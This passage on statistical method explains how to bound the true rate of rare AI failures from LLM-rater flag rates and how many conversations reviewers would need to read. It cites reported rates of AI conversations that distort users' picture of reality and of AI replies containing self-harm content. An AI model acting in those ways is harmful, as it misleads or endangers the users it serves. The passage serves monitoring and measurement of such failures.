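Developers have begun to publish how often rare behaviours occur in real use. For example, Sharma and colleagues used language models to rate Claude.ai conversations and found severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality in 0.076% of them.

If such a figure is a raw flag rate, it already limits the false-alarm rate. A rater that flags 0.076% of conversations cannot wrongly flag more than about 0.076% of the harmless ones, a bound far tighter than any test on 1,000 non-failures could give. But it leaves the true rate open. If the raters caught 60% of real cases, three false-alarm rates would give very different answers:

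| False-alarm rate | True rate implied by a flag rate of 0.076% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127% |
| 0.03% | 0.077% |
| 0.07% | 0.010% |

In the middle row, false alarms and misses cancel and the raw figure is almost exactly right.

Reviewing the flagged conversations would resolve most of this uncertainty with little work. A rate of 0.076% in 1.5 million conversations means about 1,140 were flagged. Reviewing all of them would show how many were flagged correctly, which sets a minimum for the true rate without any assumption about sensitivity. Missed cases are harder to count. To show with 95% confidence that the raters missed no more than another 0.076%, reviewers would have to read about 4,000 unflagged conversations and find no cases. For the self-harm content that Williams and colleagues put at 3.7 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, the same check would require reading about 81,000 unflagged replies.
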